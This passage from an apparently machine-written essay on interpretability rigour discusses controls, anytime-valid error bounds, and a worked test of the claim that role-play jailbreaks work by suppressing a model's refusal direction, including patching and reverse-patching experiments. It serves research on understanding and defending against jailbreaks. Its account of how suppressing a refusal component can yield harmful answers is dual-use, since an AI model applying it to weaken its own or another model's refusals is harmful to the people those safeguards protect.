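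The scrambled control may be a little too strict. It uses the same activation differences as the real direction, so it could still overlap with directions that represent the expert's choice. In a study of refusal, researchers could reduce this overlap by putting equal numbers of refused and answered requests into each scrambled group. The average difference between refusal and compliance would then cancel out, leaving only random variation in the sample.

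Eftekharizadeh treats a claim that fails its control as "not established" rather than false, because the model might use the variable through an untested pathway. For a claim that passes, Eftekharizadeh still requires a check on how much each intervention changed the activations. Two directions of equal length can remove very different amounts when ablated, as with the random direction in Leung's replication.

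### Error bounds that allow for peeking

Even with the right control, researchers can mistake chance for an effect, especially if they check the results as they come in and stop when they get the one they want. Testing at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches gives about a 19% chance of at least one false positive. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a statistical method that accounts for this repeated checking.

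The researcher first declares which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and how to draw samples of each. Every test then gets a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 if a patch restores refusal and 0 if it doesn't. The quantity of interest is the average score over the declared inputs and interventions. If the number of tests *n* is fixed in advance, the true average lies within

± √( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* )

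of the observed one with probability at least 1 − δ. To allow for a look after every test, Asiaee's simplest method replaces δ with 6δ/(π²*n*²). These smaller error allowances add up to δ over all possible values of *n*, so the researcher can stop at any point.

Allowing unlimited looks at the results widens the interval. With 100 tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 14 percentage points for a single look and 26 for unlimited looks. With 1,000 tests, the margins are about 4 and 9 points. Asiaee also gives a more complicated method that needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in many of the experiments. It saves the most tests when scores vary little, so we expect a smaller saving for a patch that restores refusal about half the time.

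Stating which interventions were used is as important as getting the arithmetic right. Asiaee compressed a small network that recognises handwritten digits, then swapped activations between images in both versions to see whether they still agreed. One compressed version agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. A claim that the compressed network "behaves like the original" is incomplete without the swap rate, just as a claim that a direction "restores refusal" is incomplete without the strength of the intervention and the kind of attack.

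Asiaee states that the method solves a problem of estimation, not identification. In GPT-2 Small, restoring three attention heads recovered 96.4% of a behaviour, and restoring a set of 13 recovered 97.2%. Both sets passed a 90% threshold after about 100 tests. The bounds can make us confident in both numbers, but we can't use them to determine which set is the mechanism.

### Working through one claim

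Xie and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the model's activations falls during attacks, and concluded that jailbreak prompts actively inhibit this direction. This finding is only evidence of association, so it does not establish that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing the refusal direction.

A lower cosine similarity might not mean that the refusal signal is weaker, because the cosine also depends on the activation's length. If a plain request produces an activation of length 10 with a component of 6 along the refusal direction, the cosine is 0.6. If a jailbreak leaves that component at 6 but adds enough in other directions to raise the length to 15, the cosine falls to 0.4. Many models rescale activations before each layer processes them, so the relative strength may be what matters, but the claim should specify whether it is about the component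 or the cosine.

*HARC* found a high refusal signal in successful attacks that used rewritten requests, which is evidence against the claim as a statement about all jailbreaks. It also found that the harm and refusal directions merge into a single axis at some layers. The claim therefore has to name a type of attack and a layer.

A testable version might be that, in this model, these role-plays get answers to requests it refuses when asked plainly, because they lower the component along the refusal direction at layer 12, at the last token of the prompt. Patching that one direction between the plain request and the role-play tests this causal claim. If the component is 10 for the plain request and 4 for the role-play, the patch adds 6 to the role-play's component. Adding 12 would instead test whether an unusually strong refusal signal can block the attack.

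Researchers can also run the patch in reverse. Lowering the component from 10 to 4 during the plain request should produce a harmful answer if the suppression is enough by itself. If restoring the component stops the attack but lowering it doesn't reproduce the attack, the role-play probably also changes something else.

| Assumption | How to check it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The direction tracks refusal, not harm or wording | Compute it from refused and answered requests matched for harm, topic and ending | The claim is about harm or wording instead |
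| The patch uses a pathway that the attack changed | Also patch the whole activation of the component being tested | The patch blocks the attack without explaining it |
| The patched value persists | Measure the component again after the patch and in later layers | A failure to restore refusal means little |
| One direction carries most of the effect | Patch the rest of the difference and leave this direction alone | Suppression is only one of several causes |
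| The score measures refusal | Grade whole replies for refusal, harm and coherence | The patch may only change the first word or garble the reply |
| The result covers the stated class | Use requests and role-play templates kept out of the search | The claim covers only the prompts tested |

The second row guards against the patching illusion, and the fourth reflects the discovery that many directions can control refusal.

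The researcher would then repeat the patch with random and scrambled directions, making changes of the same size. They would also copy the component from a role-play that failed, and make the same-sized change to harmless requests inside the same role-play. This last control would show whether the patch makes the model refuse everything.

Suppose the researcher decides beforehand that the claim predicts refusal in at least half of the patched jailbreaks, and that it is refuted if the upper limit on the restored share is below 20%. Anything in between leaves the question open. If the researcher tests 100 jailbreaks and checks the results only once, the simple bound above would refute the claim if the patch restored six refusals or fewer. If the researcher can check the results any number of times, the margin is 26 points, so even zero restored refusals would not refute the claim. The researcher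 would then have to run more tests or use a sharper bound.

To count as a success, a patch should also restore more refusals than the controls do, by a margin set in advance. If patching the refusal direction restores 60% of refusals and patching scrambled directions restores 50%, the result meets the prediction, but most of the effect is not specific to the refusal direction. If the component along the refusal direction never fell during the role-play, the explanation can be rejected without a patching experiment.

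### Too much to ask?

If identification means finding the one true mechanism, the standard might be impossible to meet in a large network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found several incompatible explanations that passed the same tests in networks small enough to search completely, and there is no obvious reason to expect fewer in a model with billions of parameters.

Joshi and colleagues reply that identification can be partial. Evidence may narrow the possibilities to a set of explanations that no available experiment can tell apart, and some purposes require less narrowing than others. Knowing the group of directions that carries a concept may be enough to steer a model, but editing a single fact requires more precise knowledge. Lin and Liu ask for even less, because they require authors only to state their assumptions, not to prove them. This seems a good answer to the objection,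 provided that authors report the surviving alternatives and don't choose one because its name is appealing.

Others doubt that researchers need this kind of explanation. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the company's interpretability team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where it could measure progress on concrete tasks. A developer who wants to stop jailbreaks could take the same view. If steering along some direction stops new attacks without changing how the model responds to harmless requests, the developer can use that steering without knowing what the direction represents.

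Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would also pass the test but fail in use. They point to steering directions and probes that worked well on familiar data and failed on new data. But researchers discovered those failures by testing on new data, which a developer can also do without identifying mechanisms. Joshi and colleagues' argument is more persuasive for jailbreaks than for many other problems, because attackers look for inputs that the developer didn't test, and knowing why a defence works gives some idea of where to look first for those inputs.

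Control may be enough for a defence, at least until someone breaks it, but the claim that "jailbreaks succeed by suppressing the refusal direction" needs further evidence because it is about how the attack works. Lin and Liu would exempt work that makes no causal claims from their requirements. This is reasonable, but authors could avoid the requirements by replacing "causes" with a vaguer verb and leaving readers to draw the same conclusion.

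Authors could also start pasting the same list of assumptions into every paper. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk and suggest that reviewers should learn to tell substantive statements from perfunctory ones. Their own coders disagreed with each other, which suggests that reviewers would find this difficult. Reviewers could probably check more easily whether authors said what result would refute their claim before they saw the test data, and whether they reported that result if it occurred.

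Even a rule fixed in advance can mislead. Eftekharizadeh later ran the self-explanation test on a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, and one of the interventions met every requirement. The audit of edit sizes showed that this intervention changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control and twelve times as much as the random control. Eftekharizadeh kept the rule unchanged, recorded the pass, and reported that the larger edits could explain it.
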